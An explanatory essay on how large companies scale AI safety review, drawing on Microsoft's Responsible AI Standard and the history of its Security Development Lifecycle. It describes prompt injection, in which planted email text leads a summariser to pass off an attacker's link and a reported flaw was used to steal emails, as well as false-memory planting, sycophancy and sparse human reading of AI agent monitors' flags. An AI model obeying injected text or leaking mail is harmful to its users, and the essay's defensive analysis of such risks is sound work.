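# How large companies organise AI safety review across hundreds of products

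## What safety review is, and why the number of products makes it hard

Safety review is a company's examination of an AI release for possible harm. It ends in a decision, a set of requirements or advice. A release is anything a team submits for review before people can use it: an AI model, a service for developers, an application, or a feature or major change to one of these. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of releases, because a procedure that works well for ten a year may be impractical for 2,500.

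### One feature from proposal to launch

Suppose a team at a large software company wants to give the company's email program a button that summarises a long thread in three sentences. The company, the feature and the figures about it are fictional, but the steps resemble those that real companies describe.

The product manager starts by stating on a review form which model writes the summary, what data it reads, who will use the button, and whether the software can do anything besides show text. Questions of fact work better here than questions of judgement. A product manager knows whether her feature reads customers' mail, but she may not know whether it is "high risk", and her launch date gives her a reason to think it isn't. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's employees now answer a small set of fact-based questions, and an automatic system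 then directs them to the requirements for their release.

The answers place the summariser in a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. It is in the middle of three tiers because it reads private mail but shows text only to someone who could already open the thread. One different answer would move it up. Microsoft, for instance, gives extra review to "Sensitive Uses", which could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent went through this review because it can act for its user, including by sending email and scheduling meetings.

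The tier also determines the tests. Testers run the summariser on ordinary threads to check whether the summaries preserve the meaning of phrases like "we will not renew". They also run it on 50 threads that contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an email in the hope that the model will obey it as a command. In four of the 50, the summary presents the attacker's link as a genuine request from a colleague. The reviewer asks the team to keep links out of summaries. The team makes the change and runs the tests again, and all 50 pass. The reviewer then records her approval. No release can pass the launch gate, a checkpoint in development, without a reviewer's approval.

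The next stage is monitoring, in which the company gives the button to 1% of its customers and checks complaints and error logs before releasing it more widely. Microsoft did something similar with Cowork, which it opened to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. A harmful fault found at this stage is called an escape, meaning that review should have caught it. If the team later wants the button to send replies as well, that change is a new release and needs a new form.

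### Review is not testing, audit or certification

Testing produces evidence, and a reviewer has to decide what that evidence is worth. A summariser that fails on one booby-trapped thread in twenty would still pass a test of 50 such threads about 8% of the time. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by fitting the basic prompts into known patterns of attack. The paper notes that even with that many prompts, a perfect score does not mean zero risk. A poor score is not conclusive either, because a safeguard outside the chatbot, such as a login, may make an attack unlikely.

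Here, an audit checks whether the company followed its process. An auditor who picked the summariser out of last year's launches would check whether the form was accurate, whether the tests came before the approval, and who signed. Her findings would not show whether the feature is harmful, because its paperwork could be complete or incomplete either way. The term is broader in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, where an audit can examine a product as well as a process. The narrower sense is closer to the "compliance audit" in DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the British government's technology department.

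In certification, an outside body attests that something meets a published standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's ISO 42001 certification covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. Because ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI work, a certificate is some evidence that a review process exists and runs in an orderly way, but very little evidence about any particular new feature.

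### Why a safe model can make an unsafe application

Microsoft sorts its AI technology into three layers. A model is the trained neural network that turns an input into an output. A platform service gives developers what they need to build on models, such as hosting, memory and testing tools. An application is what people use. For example, MAI-Image-2 is a model that makes pictures. Developers can reach it through Foundry, a platform, and the public can use it in Bing Image Creator, an application. In the email example, the model writes the sentences, but the application selects the messages, passes them to the model with instructions, and displays the result.

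Much can go wrong when an application selects text and passes it to the model. In January 2026 customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat reported a fault that the fictional summariser could also have. They had labelled certain emails confidential and set a policy to keep Copilot away from them, but Copilot used them in its answers anyway. Microsoft traced the fault to a "code issue" that let in items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they had no right to see, as Turner reported in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. That reduces the harm, but the customers' policy still failed. Testing the model alone could not have found this fault, because the model only summarised the text the application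 gave it. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a more dangerous flaw in the same product, since patched, that let attackers combine prompt injection with ordinary web weaknesses to steal emails and authentication codes.

The model itself may also behave differently inside an application. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs as source material. Unsafe answers from one small model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, yet even with those the model answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. An and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to refuse a bare question, and that a request to summarise documents looked different. The models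 tested are now old, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved almost the same with the paragraphs as without them.

Newer evidence is more mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026, both on their own and inside three scaffolds, the surrounding software that organises a model's work. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which cuts a task into pieces and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to be an artefact, since the cutting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. But the averages hid large differences. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A company therefore cannot predict how its own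 combination of model and scaffold will behave from the model's ordinary score or from the average. It has to test each combination, so a company with one model under 200 applications has 200 combinations to test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of their argument but defends some model-level safeguards. The reply seems right, partly because it is more economical for a company with many products to build a safeguard once into a model they share. Microsoft filtered violent images and images of child abuse out of the training data for its picture models, and every application built on those models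 benefits. An and colleagues also found that the models that were safest without documents mostly remained the safest with them. Model tests are therefore worth running, but they do not replace a review of the application. Application tests can also miss problems, because developers usually run them in the settings they foresee. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points to faults that emerge only when an application interacts with other systems its developers do not control.

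### What the published numbers count

Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. The company variously describes these as product and feature reviews, releases it assessed, and cases that teams submitted for expert guidance, which are not quite the same thing. A case submitted for guidance might have received weeks of scrutiny or a standard list of requirements, and one large product could presumably account for many cases. It is safest to read the figure as the number of times something entered the process, which gives little indication of how much expert attention each one got.

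In the same twelve months Microsoft received more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, which most people would not think of as products. The 450 cases can't simply be added to the 2,500, because a generative AI feature such as Cowork can be in both counts. The Sensitive Use programme has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so the latest year brought nearly twice the average of the years before it.

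Meta's number is much bigger. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, puts it at "tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews each year". That figure covers privacy, safety, security and legal checks on products of every kind, whether or not they contain AI. Privacy reviews account for a large part of it. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which describes the programme as of about 2024, gives an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or nearly 17,000 a year. Meta's total may well include a change to how long it stores a certain kind of record, while Microsoft's 2,500 would include such a change only if it involved generative AI. The two totals therefore cannot show which company reviews its AI more often, let alone more carefully, and neither Meta document gives a separate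 figure for AI.

### Too few reviewers

Specialists are harder to count than releases. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, only 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). The number had passed 400 by the end of that year, according to Nguyen's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (2024). These figures are old, and far from all of these people review releases, but the figures give a sense of how fast a rich company can add such staff.

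When releases increase faster than the number of specialists, each release gets less review time. Suppose a fictional company has 20 specialists who can each spend 1,500 hours a year on review, or 30,000 hours in all. With 2,500 releases a year, that is 12 hours per release. If releases double while the company hires four more specialists, it has 36,000 hours, or about seven per release. If a thorough examination of something like the email summariser takes 30 hours, the average release gets too little time for one in either case.

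The problem is older than AI. Microsoft faced it in software security from 2002 and responded with a mandatory process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Companies that are short of reviewers have five ways to respond, and most use several together.

The company can review less deeply. In seven hours a specialist can read the form and the test results, but she probably won't have time to try the feature on a confidential message in the Drafts folder, so she will miss faults that this kind of test would reveal.

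It can review fewer releases, giving 1,200 of them the full 30 hours and leaving the other 3,800 without specialist review. This is sensible as long as the releases are sorted correctly. If a dangerous release looks harmless on its form, no specialist will see it.

A company can let product teams review their own work. These teams know the product far better than any outsider, but they also want to launch it. The person who decides whether a worrying test result matters may be the same person who promised the feature by a certain date.

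A company can automate reviews. At Meta, AI already does the first pass in most risk reviews. But an error in the review software recurs in every release with the same weakness, while people see less and less of the raw material. Agent monitoring, a related field, gives an idea of how little people might read. Anthropic uses AI to monitor the work of AI agents, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Monitoring agents is different from reviewing products, but reading one in 2,000 flagged items would be a weak check in either case.

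The company can instead hold each release until a specialist is free. This keeps the standard of review intact but delays useful features and safety improvements alike. The wait also grows over time. If 5,000 releases arrive in a year and specialists can examine 1,200, then 3,800 are still in the queue at the end of the year. Reviewing those would take more than three years, and another 5,000 would arrive in the next year.

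## What Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle showed

### From worms to a mandatory process

Microsoft's first company-wide attempt at security review was small. Steve Lipner, then its director of security assurance, told DevX that in early 2000 the company set up the Secure Windows Initiative, a group that trained product teams and helped them check their designs and code. In *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner (2010) recalls that Microsoft began by assigning three programme managers to review Windows. The group thought it had done better with Windows XP, but then the Code Red and Nimda worms spread across the internet in 2001 by copying themselves from machine to machine, and a flaw emerged in the part of XP that finds other devices on a network.

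On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", telling them that security would now come before new features. He wrote that unless the company improved its security, people would not be willing or able to benefit from its other work, according to Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft*. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the earlier ones because it came from senior leadership.

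The memo led to the "security pushes". In a push, a whole product team stopped work on features, took security training and then looked for flaws in code it had already written. More than 8,500 Windows engineers did this for two months, and by July 2002 the Windows effort had cost over $100 million, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002). Afterwards, people from outside the team looked for flaws the push had missed. Lipner calls the pushes a fairly quick way to make a significant improvement, but also immature and ad hoc.

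The security pushes also came late in development, when a design mistake is expensive to undo, and the worms continued. In January 2003, SQL Slammer spread through Microsoft's database software, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2002. Many customers had not installed the patch. Blaster followed that summer, exploiting a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, even though that product had just been through a push. However, Howard points out in *Top Ten Strategies to Secure Your Code* that Microsoft had built the faulty component in Windows Server 2003 with an extra defence that detects this kind of attack in progress.

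Lipner and Michael Howard, a security engineer on the same team, worked to turn the pushes into a permanent process. Microsoft launched the Security Development Lifecycle in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner found the executives surprisingly easy to persuade, since everyone had seen what could go wrong and the pushes had already produced results. He admits the first version was "pretty rough".

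### Which software the mandate covered

According to Lipner and Howard's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), Microsoft required the SDL for any software it expected people to use for personal or sensitive information, to use in a business or other organisation, or to connect to the internet or another network. Their example of exempt software is a game for very young children, such as those in the "Magic School Bus" series. Even an exempt game was not allowed to weaken the security of the computer it ran on.

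These are questions of fact, like the ones Microsoft now asks its AI teams, and a product manager could answer them in a minute. They exempted few products. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Howard put the share of products under the mandate at about 90%. The mandate therefore did little triage. A security adviser sorted the projects afterwards, setting each one's milestones according to its size, complexity and risk.

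The rules Microsoft later published also cover any product that targets or attracts children of 13 and under, so the exempt product in the example would no longer be exempt. Product teams had complained that they couldn't plan a schedule if the requirements kept changing, so Microsoft required a release to meet the requirements in force on the day its team registered it. If development ran long, the team also had to meet any requirement that was more than a year old by the launch date. Microsoft kept the right to add requirements at any time if a new kind of threat appeared.

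### From the first plan to the last patch

A product team began a project by asking the central team for a security adviser, whom Microsoft staff called the "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the plans, told the product team what it would have to show before launch, and remained its contact until release. Lipner and Howard stress that the adviser helped the product team solve its own problems. The central team was small by design and could serve the whole company only by advising in this way.

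During design, the team did threat modelling. For each component, it listed what an attacker might want and every way an attacker could reach it, estimated how likely harm was, and chose a countermeasure. A 2007 flaw in Windows' DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses, shows why this is useful. The server contained a coding error that could give an attacker complete control of the machine. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard also blames the design, because anonymous strangers could reach code that only administrators should have been able to use. Reviewers reading that code line by line might not have asked who needed access to it.

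The central team agreed that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the SDL. This was their opinion, and it would have been hard to confirm with data, because nobody can count the flaws that a good threat model prevents.

While programmers wrote the code, they ran two kinds of tool on it. Code scanners check a program without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. Fuzz testing feeds the program thousands of malformed files or messages to see whether it breaks. Engineers have to set up a separate fuzz test for each file format, which is laborious, but fuzz testing finds errors that scanners miss. Microsoft still required people to review code by hand.

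The security push remained a separate stage, during beta testing. Lipner and Howard admit that this timing was a historical accident, because Windows Server 2003 happened to be in beta in early 2002. They kept it there because it made teams look at old code that nobody had touched for the new version. Howard came to regard the age of code as the best single predictor of flaws, better than its length or complexity. A colleague on the Office team disagreed in Microsoft's *Securing existing code*, writing that parts of Windows' security system had not changed in over 15 years because someone had built them properly.

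After release, a response team handled flaws reported from outside. In *Behind The Scenes*, Hensing describes a practice called variation hunting, in which an engineer reproduced a reported flaw, then searched the surrounding code for similar ones before the product team finished its fix. Howard's group then asked why its tools had not caught the flaw. The tool might have missed it, found it but ranked it too low, or ranked it correctly but had a person dismiss it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the last calls mainly for training people.

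The SDL did not catch every flaw. Windows Vista went through what Hensing calls the largest pre-release penetration test in Microsoft's history, with specialists attacking the product as a hostile outsider would. Yet in April 2007 Microsoft had to patch a serious flaw in the way Windows, including Vista, handled animated cursors. When customers asked why the SDL had missed it, Stone (2007) replied in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017* that needing a patch does not show that the SDL is ineffective, since no process catches everything. That is fair, but a company with a useless process could say the same, so the case for the SDL depends on how many flaws it missed.

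### The Final Security Review

The Final Security Review (FSR) was the SDL's launch gate. The central team judged whether the software was secure enough to release to customers, so that judgement did not rest with the people who had promised to deliver it.

In 2005 the Final Security Review (FSR) took place two to six months before the software was finished, when the team expected to make few other changes. Microsoft's later *Phase 5*, the release chapter of its published rules, recommended starting the review four to six weeks before launch and gave its length as a few days to six weeks. A six-week review that started four weeks before launch would therefore end two weeks after it.

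The product team first filled in a questionnaire, and a member of the central team then interviewed them about it. Next, the reviewers rechecked bugs that someone had first marked as security problems and later decided were harmless. This step takes little work because the list already exists, and these bugs are a likely place to find mistakes because a team close to its deadline has a reason to call bugs harmless. In Howard's example, engineers would dismiss a bug because they thought it could only crash the program, and attackers would later work out how to use it to run their own code.

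The reviewers also checked whether the software could withstand flaws recently found in similar products. For a major version they added a penetration test, sometimes with outside contractors.

Lipner and Howard say that the FSR is not simply a pass/fail exercise, and that finding every remaining flaw would be infeasible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two testers attack a product independently. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with three flaws on both lists. The second tester found a quarter of the first tester's flaws. If she also found about a quarter of all the flaws, the product has roughly 40. Together the two found 19, so the team could fix all of those, pass a rerun of the same tests, and still ship with about 21 flaws.

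Lipner and Howard use penetration testing to measure how well the earlier phases of development went, and they say it "is not the way to achieve security". So when a test finds many flaws, they want the team to go back to the phase that should have prevented them and improve the training or the tools.

The Final Security Review (FSR) could still hold up a release. Under the later rules, a release could pass, pass with exceptions, or go to senior management. The adviser could grant an exception if the remaining risk seemed tolerable, but the team had to log the problem and fix it in the next release. If the adviser and the team could not agree, the adviser could not approve the release, and they wrote a joint report for the executive in charge of the business and the executive in charge of security. A team that falsely claimed the SDL did not apply to it failed immediately, and the project's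 executives and the security executive were told.

### Did the flaws decrease, and was the SDL the reason?

Microsoft's evidence came from its security bulletins, the public notices it issues with patches. In early 2004 an engineer published counts for three products on a Microsoft blog. The Windows row compares two different products and counts only bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important. Each of the other two rows compares a single product before and after a service pack, a bundle of fixes, that followed a security push.

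| Product | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | first 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The table shows a 78% fall for Windows, but other counts show smaller falls. Naraine reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%, but doesn't give the period. Microsoft (2005) reports a 63% fall in critical or important vulnerabilities over the first year. For SQL Server, Hensing reports 16 bulletins in the two years before the service pack and three in the 27 months after it, so the improvement lasted at least 27 months.

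Lipner and Howard warn that the samples are small, which matters more for some products than for others. If bulletins arrived independently and the true rate had not changed, a split as lopsided as the 40 to 9 for Windows would happen by luck about once in 200,000 tries, compared with about once in 94 for SQL Server and once in 28 for Exchange. Lucky results are actually more likely than this, because bulletins don't arrive independently. A researcher who finds one flaw tends to look for others nearby. Microsoft also presumably chose to publicise products that had done well. Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation for the Windows result, though it is a possible one for Exchange.

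The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Windows 2000 went on sale in early 2000, a bad year for Microsoft security. Microsoft issued 100 bulletins for all its products in 2000 and 60 in 2001, before Gates wrote his memo, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches, 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002). The total rose to 72 in 2002, then fell to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, by Naraine's figures. The company's total therefore roughly halved between the launch years of the two Windows versions, and much of that fall came before the pushes. The server version of Windows improved by more than the company as a whole, but a comparison with 2001 would probably have shown a smaller improvement.

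Bulletins are also a crude measure because one bulletin can cover many flaws. In April 2004, a single Microsoft bulletin covered four new flaws in one Windows component, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Discloses Huge Number Of Windows Vulnerabilties*. Bundling flaws lowers the count without making anyone safer. The 63% figure refers to vulnerabilities, which would avoid this problem, but it is so close to the 61% for bulletins that I suspect someone used the two words interchangeably. Critics also objected that Microsoft had changed its severity scale between the two versions. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) replies that staff had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. Re-rating them was the right approach, but the staff who did it knew which result their employer would prefer.

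Microsoft also shipped Windows Server 2003 with more features switched off than the earlier version, partly because of the FSR, so it exposed less code to attack. In the two years after launch, its web server needed one security bulletin, for a component that most customers had to install themselves. Switching features off is part of the SDL, so this counts as a benefit of the SDL. But because some of the improvement came from exposing less code, the bulletin counts are weaker evidence of whether programmers had begun to write better code.

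Bulletin counts also depend on how much attention attackers give a product. According to the Office engineer who defended old code, his team's security work on Office 2003 met or exceeded the standard of the first SDL, and the product needed very few bulletins for two years. Then attackers developed methods that had still been new when it shipped, and Microsoft had to issue many bulletins. Anyone who had measured the product after one year would have judged the work a success. By contrast, SQL Server's count stayed low even though the Slammer worm must have drawn researchers to it just after its service pack came out.

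A better test attacks the old and new versions in the same way at the same time. Dan Kaminsky, an independent security researcher, did something close to this with fuzz tests of Microsoft Office. By Lipner's account, Office 2003 produced 126 exploitable flaws and Office 2010 produced seven potential ones, a fall of 94%. This comparison removes the problem of changing attention, but it covers only flaws that fuzzing can find, and Microsoft had itself spent years fuzzing Office. Office 2003 had met the first version of the standard, so the fall also shows how much the standard rose after 2003.

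Microsoft (2011) reviewed the years 2004 to 2010 in its *SDL Progress Report*. By then, prevention was only part of the programme. Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* notes that much of the report covers defences that make remaining flaws harder to exploit, for example by shuffling where a program keeps things in memory. Such defences can protect customers without reducing the number of flaws. On a mailing list for security specialists, one sceptic objected that the number and types of Microsoft's flaws hadn't changed much. In *Re*, Christey (2011), who catalogued software flaws professionally, replied that Microsoft's advisories used vague labels like "memory corruption", which made new kinds of flaw look like the old ones.

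The SDL very probably made Microsoft's software safer. Several products improved at once, by different measures, and each improvement has a plausible mechanism. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Microsoft had no comparable set of products outside the SDL, and compilers, tools and the rest of the industry were improving in the same years.

### When software ships every day

The original SDL suited products released every year or two, but an online service may change several times a day. Even if a Final Security Review (FSR) took only three days, a service that changed once every working day would need about 750 days of review work a year.

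Lipner explains that Microsoft's first answer was to sort the requirements by how often a team had to meet them. Teams working in sprints, development cycles of a few weeks, met the most critical requirements in every sprint. They met others once, at the start of a project, and put the rest into "buckets" to work through over time. As a compromise, a service could go live with some bucket requirements still unmet, which would have counted as an exception under the old gate.

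Automation made up for part of this. Howard's team insisted that anyone proposing a new SDL requirement include a way to automate it. In late 2007 Microsoft also began updating the rules once a year instead of every six months, partly to give its engineers time to build the tools first. Microsoft (2024) calls the present version "continuous SDL". Software scans the code as it changes, checks the results against the requirements, and stores the data behind each decision so that people can later see why a service passed. In 2023 the company added six requirements, retired six and made major changes to 19. Retiring requirements is easy to neglect, and in 2005 Lipner and Howard could not name one that Microsoft had dropped.

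People are still involved in the process. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, the company creates a task for each requirement for its online services, and both a security manager and a privacy manager verify it before release. But verifying individual tasks differs from the old Final Security Review (FSR), in which a reviewer could look at a whole product and judge the quality of the work behind it.

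### How the company with the SDL got hacked

In the summer of 2023, a hacking group working for the Chinese state read email at 22 organisations, including US government agencies. According to TechTarget, the hackers forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret used to prove that a login is genuine. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reports that Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the attack.

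In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major intrusions, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. According to Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), the Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", that a series of avoidable errors had let it succeed, and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The Board also found that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* adds that the Board criticised Microsoft for not being open enough after the attack.

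The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that the SDL failed. The SDL governs how Microsoft builds software, while replacing an old key is part of running a service. Reviewers carrying out a flawless FSR of the email product in 2016 would have had no reason to object to a key that was then new. But a flaw in the email service also played a part, and the Board criticised Microsoft's whole culture, which the 2002 memo had set out to change. Howard had warned in 2007 that without constant training "urgency might dissipate over time". Microsoft kept its process, tools and annual training, but the Board still thought its culture needed an overhaul.

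By then Microsoft had already announced the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, as the successor to Trustworthy Computing, according to Mackie (2024), in *Microsoft Broadens Secure Software Development Initiative*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 22 times the labour of the 2002 Windows push. Thurrott, in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, is unimpressed by the company's claim that this is the largest such effort in history. He points out that in 2002 Microsoft stopped developing its main products to fix them, which it has not done this time. He has a point, because stopping work on features is a sacrifice that every employee notices.

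Microsoft's fourth progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), states that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly there and twelve have made significant progress. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the company has shut down 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. These figures are good news, but they also show how much had piled up during twenty years with a mature security process. They count work done and don't measure whether attackers now succeed less often. Microsoft concluded that security foundations last only if a company checks them continuously and doesn't rely on periodic audits.

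### How far the comparison with AI goes

Early design work carries over to AI almost unchanged. In the fictional email summariser, the team learned during testing that an attacker's link could end up in a summary. With a threat model, the team would have started from the fact that anyone can email a customer, and might have decided to keep links out before writing any code. The delay matters little for a button that shows text, but for an agent that can send mail and book meetings, the same discovery a month before launch could mean redesigning the product.

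Independent final review also carries over to AI, including rechecking problems that the product team dismissed. Suppose the summariser's team had marked 40 bad test results as harmless. At three minutes each, a reviewer could reread them all in two hours, which even an overstretched central team could manage.

The routine for learning from faults that testing missed also applies to AI products. For the Copilot Chat fault with confidential emails, Howard's questions would be whether any test had put a confidential email in the Sent Items or Drafts folder, whether the test software detected the result, and whether somebody explained it away. Variation hunting would mean checking every other product that reads a mailbox for the same mistake.

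Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Microsoft (2026), which has extended the SDL to cover AI, says that AI output is non-deterministic and that updates to models and tools outpace traditional reviews. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. At a million requests a day, customers will get about 1,000 harmful answers daily. Security testers never had certainty either, and Lipner and Howard concede that fuzz testing is not guaranteed to find every bug. The bigger difference is in checking a fix. A tester can confirm that a programmer has corrected a buffer overrun by sending in the same file again, but after a team retrains a model or rewrites its instructions, the same prompt may get a good answer while a slightly different one still gets a bad answer.

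People also agree less about what counts as a fault in AI products than in security. Under the SDL, no release may pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity. That rule is workable because engineers mostly agree that strangers should not be able to run code on your computer, although the argument about severity scales and the dismissed crash bugs show that they took time to agree. Some AI harms are similar, such as a prompt injection that leaks a customer's mail, and a company can rate those on the old severity scale. It is less clear whether a reviewer should block a summariser that makes an angry email sound polite, since some customers would be grateful and others would walk into a meeting unprepared. No company could promise zero known cases of that, and it can't count them over the years, as Microsoft counted bulletins, until somebody decides what to include.

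Finally, an AI product can change even when its own team has done nothing. The SDL did account for outside components by requiring teams to list each one by file name, version and source, and to have a plan for patching it. But Microsoft applied its current requirements only to the new features when a team updated an existing product. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because old code mostly keeps doing what it did before. Under the same rule, if the company replaced the model behind the email summariser, nobody would have to review the summariser again, because it would have no new features, even though a different model would be writing every sentence.

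## What counts as one product, and how a company keeps track of them

How a company defines a single product determines whether it has to review an email summariser again after replacing the underlying model. The unit of review is whatever a single review decision covers, which can be a model, an application, a feature, or a change to any of these.

A fictional company has one shared model and 200 applications built on it, each with five AI features. The model changes six times a year. Last year the company's specialists examined the model and 40 of the applications, once each.

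| Unit of review | Reviews needed in a year | Share the specialists did |
|---|---|---|
| The model, once | 1 | 100% |
| Each application, once | 200 | 20% |
| Each feature, once | 1,000 | at most 20% |
| Each application, after every change to the model | 1,200 | about 3% |

Coverage for the same work can therefore be anything from 3% to 100%, depending on the unit. Twelve escapes in a year is also a rate of either six per 100 applications or one per 100 times an application received a changed model. The company could report a better figure next year just by changing the unit.

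Reviewing a model takes little effort and can find flaws that every application built on it would otherwise inherit. But it misses faults in an application's own code, such as the one that let Copilot use confidential drafts.

Reviewing each application lets reviewers consider its data and users, but some applications are very large. Over the past year, Microsoft 365 Copilot has included both the Cowork agent and a memory that keeps information about a user between conversations. Microsoft lists the two as separate case studies. A company that reviewed each application only at its original launch would not have examined either one.

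Features that pass review separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one feature reads incoming mail and another remembers what the user cares about. An attacker's email could then plant a false memory that distorts answers weeks later. Reviewing every change would catch more problems, including those caused by putting a new model behind an old feature. But most changes are minor, such as spelling corrections and new button colours, and somebody would have to pick out the few that matter.

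US bank supervisors addressed this question in 2011 in guidance on the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as scoring borrowers. The US deposit insurer reproduces the text (FDIC, 2024). If a variation of a model needed its own validation, a check that it works as intended, it counted as a separate model and was cross-referenced to the other variations. The rule is slightly circular, since a bank has to know that a difference matters before it can count the variation separately. But it means that two versions are one product only as long as a finding about one holds for the other. By that rule, a summariser is still the same product if its button colour changes, but probably not if its underlying model does.

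### Microsoft's requirements for each layer

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building and using AI, dates from 2019. The company revised it in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and then issued separate guidance on topics such as memory and agents that operate a computer. The 2026 version reorganised the rules around what a team is building or deploying, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop it.

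The Developer Chapter covers technology that Microsoft builds, with separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as the most advanced models, agents, or chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The email summariser would have to meet the core requirements for applications. If its team later let it send replies, it would also have to meet the requirements for agents.

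Agents don't have a category of their own, because the ability to act can appear in any layer. Fara-7B is a small model that Microsoft designed to operate a computer, Foundry Agent Service is a platform for building agents, and Cowork is part of an application. If agents were a separate category, the summariser would have to move to a different set of rules once it started sending email.

In every category, the first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means the team works out what capabilities the product contains and which uses would call for extra assessment. This has to come before testing, because a team that doesn't realise its product can send email won't test whether it can be made to send the wrong one. The team also has to keep this knowledge up to date, since a description such as "reads text only" may be correct in March but wrong by September if a new model can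 also read pictures in emails, including instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

One technology can go through several of these reviews. For the picture model MAI-Image-2, the developers checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand and judged the risk low. Before offering the model on Foundry, the team ran central evaluations and, because of the results, added filters for requests and pictures, with stricter filtering for images involving children. The teams that put Microsoft's picture models into consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator added further safeguards, including automated judges that scan each finished picture. The platform evaluations led to new safeguards even though the model had already done well, which suggests that checking again at another layer is useful. However, Microsoft chose the example and doesn't report how many problems were found at each layer.

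The new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, for its own employees or for people who use its websites and products. The deploying team starts with the developer's documentation. If the use is on Microsoft's restricted list, the deployment can't go ahead, and if it is a Sensitive Use, it gets extra review. The team then assesses what could go wrong in the setting where Microsoft will use the application. Once there is a plan, the team records the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal AI asset registry.

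### Google's two levels of launch review

Google describes its arrangement mainly in terms of who decides. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. The many application launches go through launch infrastructure (presumably software that tracks launches and their approvals), central reviews by risk experts, and various forums for applications.

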